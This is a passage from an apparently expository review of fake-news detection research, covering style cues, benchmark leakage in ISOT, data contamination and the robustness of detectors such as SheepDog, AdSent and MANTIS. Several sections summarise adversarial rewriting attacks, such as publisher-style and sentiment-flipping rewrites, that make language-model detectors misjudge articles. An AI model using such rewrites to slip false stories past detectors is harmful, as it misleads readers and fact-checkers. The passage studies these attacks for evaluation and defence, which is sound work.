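The same rule applies to origin, with "a machine wrote it" in place of s. The fraction is then 1 only if machines write the same share of false articles as of true ones, which is a stronger condition than the third premise. American newspapers don't meet it. In their audit, Russell and colleagues found errors in 41 percent of articles labelled AI-generated and 5 percent of those labelled human. Of 10,000 newspaper articles, about 520 would be AI-generated and 9,090 human-written. At those error rates, roughly 213 of the first group and 455 of the second would contain an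 error. Machine origin is therefore some evidence of inaccuracy, but an editor who rejected every AI-generated article would throw out about 307 error-free ones and still publish two-thirds of those with errors.

The premise about human liars has some support. In *The Language of Fake News*, Grieve and Woodfield compared the real and invented articles of Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who fabricated stories. His real news contained more information and expressed more conviction. Studying one reporter at one newspaper avoids differences in house style, which could mislead the comparison. A University of Birmingham article about this research explains that sensational stories from social media will differ in formality from a serious newspaper's, but formality doesn't distinguish deceptive reporting from honest reporting.

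One reporter is a small sample, and Blair's invented stories may have been thinner because he had no notes from events he hadn't attended. A language model attends no events, so its true and false stories wouldn't differ in that way.

### Partisan style and false claims

Style was already a poor guide to truth when people wrote nearly all the news. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) studied 1,627 articles that nine political publishers posted on Facebook over seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream (ABC News, CNN and Politico), three were hyperpartisan on the left and three were hyperpartisan on the right. Journalists at BuzzFeed checked the articles claim by claim, so the labels apply to individual articles rather than publishers. Potthast and colleagues counted as fake the 299 articles that the journalists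 had rated mostly false or a mixture of true and false, 291 of which came from the hyperpartisan publishers.

Their classifier used features such as short runs of letters, common function words, readability scores and the share of quoted words. For the political articles, they always tested it on publishers it hadn't been trained on. For satire, they used a separate collection of 360 articles.

| Task | F1 using style | F1 from giving every article that label |
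|---|---|---|
| Find hyperpartisan articles among mainstream ones | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Find satire among real news | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Find fake articles among hyperpartisan ones | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Style was a good guide to whether an article was hyperpartisan. A classifier trained on no left-wing articles still recognised 74 percent of them as hyperpartisan, because left-wing and right-wing publishers wrote in very similar styles. But style didn't help to find the false articles within the hyperpartisan group. Accuracy was 55 percent, while calling every article real would have scored 61 percent.

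Potthast and colleagues left the mainstream articles out of that last test, and this choice decided the result. If they had included them, a classifier could have appeared to detect fake news just by recognising partisan prose, since 97 percent of the fakes were partisan. But 204 of the 291 hyperpartisan fakes mixed truth and falsehood, so a style-based classifier might have done better on stories that were entirely invented.

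They still had hopes for style, partly because they thought authors had little control over their own, which LLMs have since changed.

### True and false text from the same model

To test machine-written text, Schuster and colleagues imagined two people writing with the same language model. A responsible user keeps the model's suggestion only if it is correct, and a malicious user keeps it only if it is false. The detector has to tell which user produced the article.

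For the first dataset, they had Grover, the news generator described earlier, add a one-sentence answer to the end of CNN articles that came with questions. They discarded the 29 percent of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest by hand, counting an answer as fake if any part of it was false. They also deleted the sentence that contained the real answer, so the detector couldn't compare the two. For an article about a dispute over Argentine grain taxes, the question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. Grover named an opponent of the president, but it was the president herself who had done so, and nothing in the style of Grover's answer shows the mistake.

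The second dataset used *New York Times* articles. Schuster and colleagues deleted "not" or "no" in some places and added one in others, keeping the total number of negations the same. They used a language model to find places where an added negation would read naturally. They labeled the original articles real and the altered ones fake.

The detector was the largest version of Grover, trained further on examples of each task.

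| What the detector had to decide | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Machine-written answer added to an article | 71% |
| True or false | Two statements inverted | 53% |
| True or false | Six statements inverted | 65% |
| True or false | Ten statements inverted | 65% |
| Human or machine | Whole article | 94% |
| Human or machine | One machine-written sentence added to an article | 95% |
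| Human or machine | Answer added to an article, by Grover or from the original text | 83% |

The detector could detect a single machine-written sentence at the end of a long human-written article, but it could hardly tell when two of an article's statements had been turned into their opposites.

However, comparing 71 percent with 94 percent exaggerates the difference because the two scores come from different texts by different generators. The fairest comparison uses the CNN answers for both tasks, where the detector scored 83 percent on origin and 71 percent on truth. Answer length also accounted for part of the 71 percent. Longer answers have more chances to contain a mistake, and a classifier that used only length scored 56 percent, compared with 51 percent for always choosing the more common label. When the false answers were ten words or shorter, the detector's accuracy dropped to 62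 percent.

The negation test has a different flaw because some of its "fake" articles weren't false. Human readers, who saw the negations highlighted, accepted 41 percent of the altered articles as real. Schuster and colleagues checked those articles and found that the negation had changed the meaning in only 60 percent of them. So at least 16 percent of the altered articles probably still said what the originals did. But a perfect detector would still have scored about 92 percent on a balanced set, so bad labels can't explain a score of 53.

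Two volunteers also judged about 100 of the CNN answers. One saw only what the detector saw and had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and had an F1 of 0.84. With one person in each condition, the size of the gap between them is very uncertain. But the detector did about as well as the person who couldn't check anything, which suggests that the articles held too little information for either to do better. The detector could use anything in the article, including its claims, so this limit applies to judging from the text alone, not only to judging from style.

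The later paper *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) disputes the premise that a model's style is the same for true and false statements. In Schuster's CNN test, Grover only answered a question, and the user introduced the falsehoods by choosing which answers to keep. According to the 2025 paper, asking a model outright for fake news leaves a trace in the text. To detect it, the method has a model reconstruct an article under an instruction to make it fake, and measures the probability the model assigns to the article's original words. Those probabilities are higher for machine-written fake news than for machine-written real news. The paper also notes that imitating real news weakens the signal.

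If the finding holds up, the premise that style cannot show whether a story is true is too strong for news that a model was asked to invent. But the trace comes from the instruction, not the falsehood. It would not appear if a model made a mistake while trying to be accurate, or if someone asked for an article about something untrue that they believed.

### True news that a machine has paraphrased

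A detector trained on data where machine-written text appears mostly in false articles will reject the work of honest writers who use LLMs. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT write false articles from the headlines and summaries of existing fake stories. They then trained ten detectors, a large and a base version of each of five language models, on true articles by people and false articles by both people and ChatGPT.

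On celebrity news from GossipCop, the detectors caught 98 to 100 percent of ChatGPT's false articles but only 56 to 78 percent of those written by people. But when ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, the large RoBERTa detector accepted only 24 percent of them as true, and the best of the ten detectors accepted 58 percent.

Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data mostly fixed this. RoBERTa then correctly classified 91 percent of the paraphrases as true, and it caught 84 percent of the false articles by people, up from 78 percent. But the comparison leaves out true articles by people, where a follow-up study found a drawback to the fix.

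In that study, Su and colleagues varied who had written the training articles. One of their mixtures produced the case described earlier, in which a detector caught only 26 percent of human-written fakes. The table shows the share of articles that the large RoBERTa detector judged correctly after training on several other mixtures.

| True training articles by | False training articles by | True, by people | True, by machine | False, by people | False, by machine |
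|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| People | One-third machine | 77% | 22% | 80% | 100% |
| People | Machine | 98% | 20% | 12% | 100% |
| Half and half | Half and half | 67% | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Machine | People | 29% | 95% | 92% | 4% |

A modest amount of machine-written fake news in the training data was enough to make the detector label most paraphrased true stories false. In the last row, where machines wrote all the true training articles and people wrote all the false ones, the detector mostly labelled human writing false and machine writing true. It had largely learned to detect whether a person or a machine wrote an article, although its training labels were about truth. Training on the even mix in the fourth row avoided both mistakes, but the detector then labelled a third of the true articles by people false.

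The first row is evidence against the view that machine-written text gives no sign of whether it is true. A detector trained only on human writing classified all four groups fairly well, including two kinds of machine-written article that were not in its training data. If true and false machine-written articles looked alike, its accuracy on those two kinds should have been close to chance.

But ChatGPT produced the true articles by paraphrasing complete ones and invented the false articles from a headline and a summary, and the false ones were shorter. The detector could have used that difference, or the subjects of the stories, to tell them apart. Schuster's CNN test is better on this point because the same model answered the same kind of question in both classes. The balance also disappeared on political news, where the detector trained on human writing accepted only 31 percent of the true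 articles written by people. Su and colleagues recommend training on human-written articles alone when the news to be screened resembles the training collection, and mixing in some machine-written articles when it doesn't.

### False stories by people using AI

In both of those studies, researchers generated the false articles in bulk. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that came closer to how a person might produce fake news. At Penn State University in spring 2024, 110 students and staff used LLMs to produce 252 false stories, with prizes of up to $500 for the most persuasive. Another 84 people then judged 18 stories each, half of them real, without using the internet. GPT-4o judged the same stories.

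The human judges and GPT-4o each recognised about 60 percent of the false stories, but GPT-4o correctly recognised 68 percent more of the real ones than the judges did. Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o did better because it had trained on recent online news, in which case it was partly remembering the stories. The human judges had reason to be suspicious because they knew the set contained fakes, and the researchers had deliberately picked unusual real stories.

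About a quarter of the stories came from writers who had asked the model for a particular style, but this made little difference to detection. GPT-4o caught 58 percent of those stories and 59 percent of text-only stories overall, and Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 71 and 68 percent. The subject mattered more. On false stories about local events, GPT-4o caught 29 percent and Gemini 46 percent, while a majority of the human judges was right on 67 percent. There were only about 24 such stories, but local knowledge seems to have helped the judges, because people at Penn State know their own town and an LLM's training data contains little about it.

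The competition doesn't test the argument about origin, because it had no true stories written with an LLM. If people wrote the real articles, a detector that only separates human from machine writing could have scored nearly 100 percent without checking whether any story was true. A platform that saw that score might easily mistake the detector for a solution to fake news.

### Falsehoods set in accurate text

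Since 2024, models have become much better at recognising invented stories. Several of the same researchers built a larger benchmark, MANYFAKE, from the methods that the competition's writers had used (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026, *Many Ways to Be Fake*). It contains 6,798 false articles, which LLMs wrote and refined. Most began with a claim that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated.

The table shows the share of repeatedly revised false articles that three models caught. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a medium amount of reasoning before answering.

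| How the article is false | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built around a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| Invented from a topic alone | 10% | 67% | 92% |
| True claim in an invented context | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| False story modelled on a real article | 12% | 64% | 75% |
| True claim with small details changed | 2% | 52% | 66% |
| True claim in the wrong context | 2% | 47% | 66% |

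Gemini 3 Flash missed only one in twenty articles built around a false claim, but it missed a third of those with small details changed. When the refinement meant choosing the best of several versions, Gemini missed 39 percent of the articles with changed details.

Wang and colleagues credit part of the progress to reasoning. The evidence is clear for Gemini, which scored higher with more reasoning on every kind of article. GPT-5.1 did better with reasoning on three kinds of article in the table and worse on the other three.

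The benchmark contains no true articles, so a model that called everything false would score 100 percent. GPT-4o's 2 percent may reflect a tendency to accept any article as true as much as a weakness at spotting fakes, and Gemini's 95 percent would mean little if it also rejected a lot of real news. In Lai's study of entertainment news, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged very few true stories, which suggests that it doesn't. But that study may have used different instructions and settings, and the error rate on true articles as polished as MANYFAKE's is unknown.

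The labels are also less certain where the score is lowest. The researchers labeled an article false based on how they had it made, without checking every article claim by claim. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 480 articles and could not confirm 18 as true or false. Those 18 are too few to explain a miss rate of one in three, unless such cases are concentrated among the subtler articles.

In MANYFAKE's summaries of Gemini's reasoning, wrong facts and wrong names were the most common grounds for the model's correct verdicts. Such summaries are an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer, but if they are roughly right, Gemini caught the false stories by using knowledge of the world. A detector of that kind is limited by its knowledge, not by the argument that style can't reveal truth. Many Snopes claims are old enough for a model's training data to cover them, but a false story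 about this morning's events may contradict nothing the model learned in training.

### Distrust of a kind of news

A model that doesn't rely on tone can still rely on something other than truth. Lai, who ran the rewriting test on 50 celebrity stories, also measured how often four models flagged true GossipCop stories as fake, comparing entertainment stories with hard news.

| Model | True entertainment stories flagged (of 1,421) | True hard news flagged (of 379) |
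|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged few stories of either kind, with no real difference between the two kinds. Since rewriting the celebrity stories as hard news hadn't reduced the errors, Lai looked at the reasons DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 of the errors. In 34 percent, the reason was that a claim about someone's private life was impossible to verify. Another 25 percent showed a general distrust of entertainment journalism, and 7 percent showed both patterns. The remaining third fitted neither.

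So the two models seem to have judged many stories by the kind of news they were. That may be a sensible starting point if gossip is less reliable on average, but the kind of news cannot show whether a particular story is true, and judging by it puts accurate entertainment reporters at a disadvantage.

Lai tried to correct the bias by telling the models to act as fact-checkers of entertainment news. DeepSeek then accepted 77 of the 155 true stories it had been flagging and caught about as many false stories as before. Some of those 77 verdicts would probably have changed anyway, given how often DeepSeek reversed itself when Lai repeated the question. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

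### Style as a way to decide what to check first

Defenders of style analysis can accept most of this evidence and still want to use it. Fact-checkers can't read everything, but they could use a style score to choose the most suspicious articles to read first. A mistake would then waste a few minutes of someone's time, since nobody removes an article because of its score. SSRC's *Authentic Language in Fake News* takes this position. It concedes that style analysis won't catch fakes that follow the conventions of news writing, but argues that the method "will winnow the field of fake content."

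Potthast and colleagues proposed the same use for their classifier, which flagged 89 percent of hyperpartisan articles and 38 percent of mainstream ones. On their 1,627 articles, that leaves about 1,027 to check. If the classifier flags false hyperpartisan articles as often as accurate ones, those 1,027 include about 262 of the 299 fakes. Fact-checkers would then have 37 percent fewer articles to read but would miss 12 percent of the fakes. That reduction is useful but modest, and the articles date from a time when partisan writers weren't disguising their prose.

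In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI has made influence campaigns faster and larger, while the quality of their content has stayed low. They studied nine campaigns. Graphika, the social media analytics company that published the report, says some have links to the Chinese and Russian governments. The summary of a related Cyberwarcon talk, *Cheap Tricks, High-Impact* (2025), mentions broken grammar and templated text.

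Detecting badly made material is worthwhile because it can reach many people. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic hosts, automated narration and duplicated content. The channels repeat themselves and post in step with one another, which gives software many patterns to recognise. But they only occasionally inserted invented events among videos that imitated ordinary news reports. Their style could help to find the network, but someone would still have to work out which events had happened.

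Evidence that campaigns write badly is also somewhat circular, because researchers can only study the campaigns they find, and sloppy ones are easier to find. NewsGuard reported a sharp rise in Russian operations that impersonate trusted news brands, and these operations are clearly trying to look professional.

Ranking articles by style would put the best-written false stories last, so fact-checkers might never read them. A fact-checking desk could guard against this by spending part of its time on articles picked at random from the full set, which would also let it estimate how many false stories the ranking misses.

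## What a high benchmark score measures

If style is poor evidence of truth, the 98 or 99 percent scores of many detectors need explaining. Several of these results come from ISOT, a collection that pairs Reuters articles with articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma audited ISOT and found that a detector needs very little information to score that well.

### What the ISOT articles give away

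Every ISOT article comes with a subject field. The subject of every true article is either "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and every false article has one of six other subjects, such as "left-news". Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and its F1 was 1.000. If a detector's input includes the field, its score therefore doesn't measure how well it can classify articles from their text.

The text contains two more giveaways. The name Reuters appears in 99.2 percent of the true articles and 0.04 percent of the false ones. Many articles appear more than once. In an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4 percent) also occurred word for word in the training set, so a classifier could label them correctly by memorizing the training articles.

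Removing the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates made little difference. A simple classifier given only titles and bodies had an F1 of 0.9935. Deleting the agency's name and the duplicates lowered it to 0.9814. A careful researcher could fix all three problems, still report an F1 of 0.98, and reasonably believe that the detector was sound.

The remaining signal was house style, spread across the whole vocabulary. Words such as "said" and the days of the week counted towards "real", while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" counted towards "fake". When Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the most weight, F1 was still 0.926. Training on only 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933. A program that can't look anything up is unlikely to have learned to check political news from so few examples.

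The classifier may still have made some use of the articles' claims. But ISOT contains no false Reuters articles and no true articles from the flagged sites, so a detector that recognises Reuters would get the same score as one that recognises truth. Training a more powerful model on the same articles would not favour recognising truth over recognising Reuters.

### New topics and a badly placed cut-off

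Verma next trained detectors on some subjects and tested them on others. The true articles were about US politics in training and world news in testing. Both sets came from Reuters, so this was a fairly mild test.

The table compares the best of the word-counting classifiers with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters.

| Measure | Word counts: random split | Word counts: new topics | DistilBERT: random split | DistilBERT: new topics |
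|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 as deployed | 0.990 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 with the original share of fakes restored | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| F1 with the best possible cut-off | 0.992 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.802 |
| AUROC | 0.9995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

The drop from 0.990 to 0.807 looks like a large loss of skill, but much of it has another cause. Fakes made up 46 percent of the random test set and only 12 percent of the new-topic set. On the new topics, the word-counting classifier caught 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 5.5 percent of the true articles. The effect on 1,000 articles depends heavily on the mix:

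| Fakes per 1,000 articles | Fakes caught | True articles flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 438 | 29 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 119 | 113 | 48 | 70% | 0.81 |

The classifier has the same error rates in both rows. F1 differs only because one row has more true articles to flag by mistake.

The remaining drop, from 0.990 to 0.943, could occur because the cut-off is in the wrong place for the new topics, because the classifier does worse on them at scoring fakes above true articles, or both. Moving the cut-off can fix only the first problem, and finding the right place for it requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a newsroom usually wouldn't have.

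To isolate the second problem, Verma uses average precision, which averages the precision over all possible cut-offs. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision doesn't depend on a single cut-off, but it does depend on the mix, because precision falls when fakes are rarer, as the example above shows. The audit therefore overstates the genuine loss by treating the whole 5.2-point drop as unaffected by the mix. AUROC depends on neither the cut-off nor the mix, and it fell less, from 0.9995 to 0.987. This means the classifier put about 1.3 percent of fake–real pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.05 percent.

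DistilBERT did better than the word-counting classifier on the random split but much worse on new topics. There it wrongly flagged about 77 percent of the true articles, and even with the original mix restored, its F1 was only 0.689. This failure wasn't visible during training, because the model's F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects, where developers normally check a model. It failed on new topics in all five training runs. These results cover one model and one training recipe, so they don't show that every larger model would do worse, but they do show that a worse detector can get a better ISOT score.

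The last test in the audit used LIAR, the collection of short political statements. Detectors trained on all of ISOT ranked LIAR's true and false statements almost at random, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Each was less accurate than labeling every statement true, which would have been right 56 percent of the time. DistilBERT did slightly better than the other detectors here, so its greater losses were specific to the new topics.

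Verma calls this the decisive test, but ISOT articles average 415 words and LIAR statements average 18, so the test changed the format as well as the sources. Das and Dodge found that detectors trained on LIAR itself also do badly. The test shows that ISOT detectors have not learned to judge truth in general, but it is weaker evidence about how they would handle full-length articles from other sources.

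### Labels that belong to the publisher

ISOT isn't the only collection that labels whole publishers. For any article in such a collection,

P(false | publisher, claims) = P(false | publisher) = 0 or 1.

Once a detector has identified the publisher, checking an article's claims can't improve its score, because the benchmark counts an accurate report on a propaganda site as false and a mistaken report from a trusted newswire as true.

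LUN has labels of this kind, which probably explains why SheepDog beat plain RoBERTa by 10.9 points on unaltered LUN articles, a much larger margin than on the other two collections. The result is odd because SheepDog is trained to give the same verdict on restyled copies of an article, which should help mainly when someone has disguised the test articles.

Wu and colleagues say that LUN's training and test articles come from different sites. In their explanation, plain RoBERTa learns patterns specific to the training sites, which are useless on new ones, while SheepDog has learned to ignore them and loses no performance. This explanation holds only if the articles were split by site, which is doubtful because they describe the split as random.

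RoBERTa's score of only 82 on LUN supports the explanation, since detectors tested on familiar publishers in ISOT reach 99. Extra training text is unlikely to be the main reason for SheepDog's gain, since UDA, which trains BERT on back-translated copies, improved on plain BERT by only 2 points. But even SheepDog's 93 on LUN measures agreement with publishers' reputations, and a detector that ignores publishers' style can still recognise them by their topics.

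A classifier that learns to recognize publishers can also harm honest ones. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, found signs that classifiers were biased against credible news sites that were small or leaned conservative.

### Splitting by source, topic and date

The same study found that a classifier's performance varied considerably with the dataset, evaluation design, metric, outside events and article topics. A single score from a random split does not show this variation. Researchers can instead keep whole publishers, topics or periods out of the training set, and each choice removes different cues.

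Splitting the training and test data by source keeps a detector from using the habits of particular sites, though it can still use habits that many unreliable sites share. Splitting by topic removes cues such as the names of politicians who appear mostly in false stories. Splitting by date imitates real use, because a detector always has to judge news newer than its training data.

Date splits can be misleadingly easy. On ISOT, the word-counting classifier did no worse when Verma trained it on older articles and tested it on newer ones, with an F1 of 0.991 after the mix of classes was restored. Reuters didn't change its house style between the two periods. The same weakness may affect GossipCop, whose true stories all come from E! Online. Wu and colleagues split it by date, which leaves that outlet's style in both the training and test sets.

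Wan and colleagues made topic splits harder by reversing the link between topic and label in the test data, as they had done with sentiment. For comparison, they also trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80.7 percent with the random sample to 35.1 percent with the reversed split on the Tianchi collection, and from 73.9 to 47.8 percent on Twitter15, a set of rumours from Twitter. On GossipCop it fell only from 88.2 to 85.3 percent, and on three other collections it stayed above 95 percent.

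These percentages seem to come from very small test sets. The GossipCop figures match 30 and 29 correct verdicts out of 34. The largest drops are too big to be chance, but the small ones could be. A detector that does well on a topic split may still rely on some other cue. The topic split barely changed scores on GossipCop, yet DeBERTa failed badly there when the researchers reversed the link between truth and how predictable the wording was.

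Wan and colleagues also tried to remove every cue except the facts. They started from quiz-like questions with known answers, had an LLM supply a plausible wrong answer to each, and used rules to turn both answers into plain statements. One of the true statements is that people were last on the moon in December 1972. Detectors that did well on vaccine tweets scored only slightly above 50 percent on these statements. The test is harsh, since a person without a reference book would also miss many of them, but it comes closest to measuring whether a detector judges truth, and these detectors mostly did not.

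### Models that may have read the answers

No split of the data can control what an LLM was already trained on. PolitiFact's stories and the fact-checks that supplied their labels have been online for years, and an LLM's training text may include both. Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, call this benchmark data contamination and warn that statements from LIAR's test set often appear in the text used to train LLMs.

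To find out how much contamination could matter, the researchers deliberately trained GPT-4o mini on test material with the correct labels. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 on claims from social media and from 0.40 to 0.52 on stories the researchers had written. The first increase is the source of their main finding that contamination inflates performance by up to 23 percent. That figure measures the effect of thorough contamination and doesn't measure how much contamination has inflated anyone's published results.

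They also tested whether 17 LLMs that they hadn't contaminated relied on memory. They replaced the names in LIAR2, an enlarged version of LIAR, so that a claim about Pfizer became a claim about an invented company called VaxGen, and added background where needed. A model that only remembers what people say about Pfizer should do worse on the altered claim. Llama-3-70B lost 9.8 points, but 14 of the 17 models changed by less than 4 points in either direction. None was more than about 34 percent accurate on the altered statements, so most had little accuracy to lose.

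Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, checked whether swapping names detects contamination at all. They contaminated nine LLMs to different degrees and calculated

SSA factor = (accuracy before the swap − accuracy after) × share of verdicts that changed × 100.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, this rose almost exactly in step with the contamination (correlation of at least 0.97). So the method works on contamination that researchers added themselves. The small changes in the 17 models suggest that most weren't relying heavily on names, though they could still have recognised a statement from the rest of its wording.

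The publisher attack sharply lowered GPT-3.5's score on PolitiFact, which is further evidence against simple recall. If the model had relied on memorized PolitiFact verdicts, a change of style shouldn't have lowered its score so much. Newer models were trained on more text and may have memorized more, so this result may not hold for them.

Testing on new claims is the obvious way to keep a detector from relying on memory. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a new test every month from recent news, and its first edition had 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025. An LLM wrote both the true and the false claims, and people checked them. The false claims could still differ from the true ones in some way that a detector can exploit.

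*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) tested six LLMs on an older and a newer set of claims. Contamination was lower on the newer claims for every model, but it didn't disappear, because a model can settle many new claims with old knowledge. Across the paper's experiments, contamination changed F1 by up to 11.34 points.

It seems wrong to treat all use of prior knowledge as cheating. A fact-checker who rejects a new claim because it contradicts something she already knows is doing her job. But remembering the published verdict on a test item helps only if that item comes up again. A benchmark score that combines the two overstates how well the model will do on future news.

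### Whether a flawed benchmark can still rank detectors

One defence of the old benchmarks is that they test every detector the same way. If shortcuts raise all the scores, 99 percent may not mean much, but a detector that scores 99 should still be better than one that scores 95. Without shared collections, researchers would each choose their own test, and nobody could compare the results.

This can be tested with the scores that Wu and colleagues report from before and after their publisher attack. These are the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring of their ten trained detectors, by macro-F1 on unaltered LUN articles.

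| Detector | Unaltered | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| KPT (fine-tuned language model) | 84.1 | 52.2 |
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned language model) | 83.7 | 53.3 |
| SentGCN (smaller network) | 79.7 | 63.0 |
| SAFE (smaller network) | 79.5 | 66.3 |

The best and worst of the ten detectors swapped ranks. The rank correlation across all ten was −0.79 on LUN, 0.58 on GossipCop and 0.71 on PolitiFact, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

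So the defence works fairly well for PolitiFact, where journalists rated individual stories, and fails for LUN, where the labels were assigned to publishers. The unaltered LUN scores differed by less than five points, so small differences decided the original order. But the scores after the attack were 14 points apart, too far to dismiss as noise. DistilBERT's reversal on ISOT follows the same pattern. Memorisation can also change rankings, and *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* reports that contamination distorted the order of the systems it tested.

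### Checks for a claimed accuracy

A reader can apply most of these checks to a published result without running any code.

- Find out who labelled the articles. If the labels came from a list of publishers, the score may measure how well the detector recognises publishers.
- Look for a very simple baseline, such as a classifier that sees only the metadata or trains on 1 or 2 percent of the articles. If it does nearly as well, the task is easier than judging truth.
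- See whether the researchers removed duplicates before dividing the articles into training and test sets.
- Look for results on publishers and topics that were missing from the training set. A date split alone isn't enough.
- If the detector is an LLM, compare the date of the test articles with the end of its training data.
- Recalculate the precision for the share of fakes you expect to see, using the recall and the false positive rate.
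- Convert any gap between two detectors into a number of articles.

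## Whether robustness results hold outside their authors' own tests

The SheepDog, AdStyle, AdSent and MANTIS papers each report that their own detector beats the alternatives on rewritten articles. In each case, the team that built the detector also chose the kinds of rewriting, the LLM that did it and the rival detectors. Some of these teams have since tested one another's work, which shows how a detector performs on tests its developers didn't set.

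### The same detectors in different tests

The table shows macro-F1, except in the union rows. Wu and colleagues built the publisher-style sets, Tahmasebi and colleagues built the two tests of tone below them, and *MANTIS* supplies the rest. SheepDog is built on RoBERTa. AdSent and the *MANTIS* detector are built on Llama-3.1-8B, so the table also includes RoBERTa and Llama with ordinary fine-tuning and no defence. A dash means these papers give no result.

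| Test | RoBERTa | SheepDog | Llama | AdSent | *MANTIS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact: publisher styles (four sets) | 75.0–78.3 | 79.9–82.4 | – | 84.4–87.7 | 82.0–88.6 |
| PolitiFact: false made positive, true made negative | 59.8 | 78.4 | – | – | – |
| PolitiFact: all articles made neutral | – | 83.0 | – | 87.8 | – |
| PolitiFact: style / emotion / framing | 81.5 / 89.9 / 80.8 | 79.8 / 85.4 / 75.8 | 88.7 / 91.8 / 89.1 | 89.9 / 92.2 / 86.5 | 90.7 / 92.6 / 90.0 |
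| PolitiFact: union attack success rate | 17.1% | 16.5% | 11.8% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| GossipCop: publisher styles (four sets) | 70.5–72.6 | 74.4–76.0 | – | – | – |
| GossipCop: false made positive, true made negative | 58.0 | 70.6 | – | – | – |
| GossipCop: all articles made neutral | – | 39.6 | – | 78.3 | – |
| GossipCop: style / emotion / framing | 73.1 / 73.3 / 75.1 | 75.8 / 76.2 / 77.0 | 75.3 / 76.2 / 75.4 | 73.5 / 74.6 / 73.7 | 77.4 / 78.3 / 78.5 |
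| GossipCop: union attack success rate | 15.7% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

SheepDog's training carries over to some attacks that its developers never tried. When Tahmasebi and colleagues changed the sentiment of PolitiFact stories, SheepDog lost 11.5 points, compared with 21.5 for RoBERTa. Park and colleagues retrained SheepDog on a different sample of PolitiFact, and it raised AUROC from 0.855 to 0.901 under publisher-style attacks, and from 0.831 to 0.890 when Gemini Pro did the rewriting instead of GPT-3.5.

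On the PolitiFact tests in *MANTIS*, SheepDog scored lower than undefended RoBERTa under all three kinds of rewriting. On GossipCop, the same training nearly halved RoBERTa's union rate. Since the training helped on celebrity news but not on political news, it hasn't simply taught the detector to ignore style.

*MANTIS* supplies the comparison between AdSent and plain Llama that Tahmasebi and colleagues left out. On GossipCop, plain Llama beat AdSent under all three kinds of rewriting, but on PolitiFact AdSent had the lower union rate, by about three articles. The two groups trained Llama with different settings, which may explain some of these results, but they provide little evidence that rewriting every article before judging it is worthwhile.

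AdSent's union rate is lower than SheepDog's on PolitiFact and higher on GossipCop. The second result partly reflects AdSent's higher score on the original articles, since it had more correct verdicts to lose. We can instead count the articles that a detector judges correctly in the original and in all three rewrites:

share right throughout = accuracy on originals × (1 − union attack success rate).

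This gives *MANTIS* the highest figure on both datasets. On GossipCop it gets 75 percent, while SheepDog and AdSent are about level at 70 and 69. On PolitiFact *MANTIS* gets 87 percent, AdSent 82 and SheepDog 73.

It had an advantage, though, because GPT-5-mini wrote both its training and test rewrites, following the same six descriptions. The publisher-style sets allow a fairer comparison between *MANTIS* and AdSent, since neither trained on them. AdSent was ahead on the two sets where true stories imitate the *National Enquirer*, and *MANTIS* was ahead on the two where they imitate *The Sun*, but none of those leads exceeds about three articles.

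The papers also include fewer separate experiments than their number suggests. SheepDog's macro-F1 on the four publisher-style sets of PolitiFact is identical to two decimal places in all three papers, so the later two evidently reused the figures from Wu and colleagues. Neither of the later papers tested AdStyle, so its only results come from its developers.

Wan and colleagues tested three older defences, CMTR, DISC and CATCH, that other groups had designed to counter biases in training data. When a sentiment cue planted in the training data was reversed at test time, the defences' average accuracy fell from 77–78 percent to 9–17 percent. BERT, with no defence, fell from 78 to 9 percent. This test is harsher than rewriting articles after training, because the misleading cue was in the training data, but the defences were designed to resist such cues.

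### How SheepDog scored both 39.6 and 76.2

The largest conflict in the table concerns SheepDog on GossipCop. Tahmasebi and colleagues report 39.6 when all articles are neutral in tone. *MANTIS* reports 76.2 on its emotion test, which also uses neutral rewrites.

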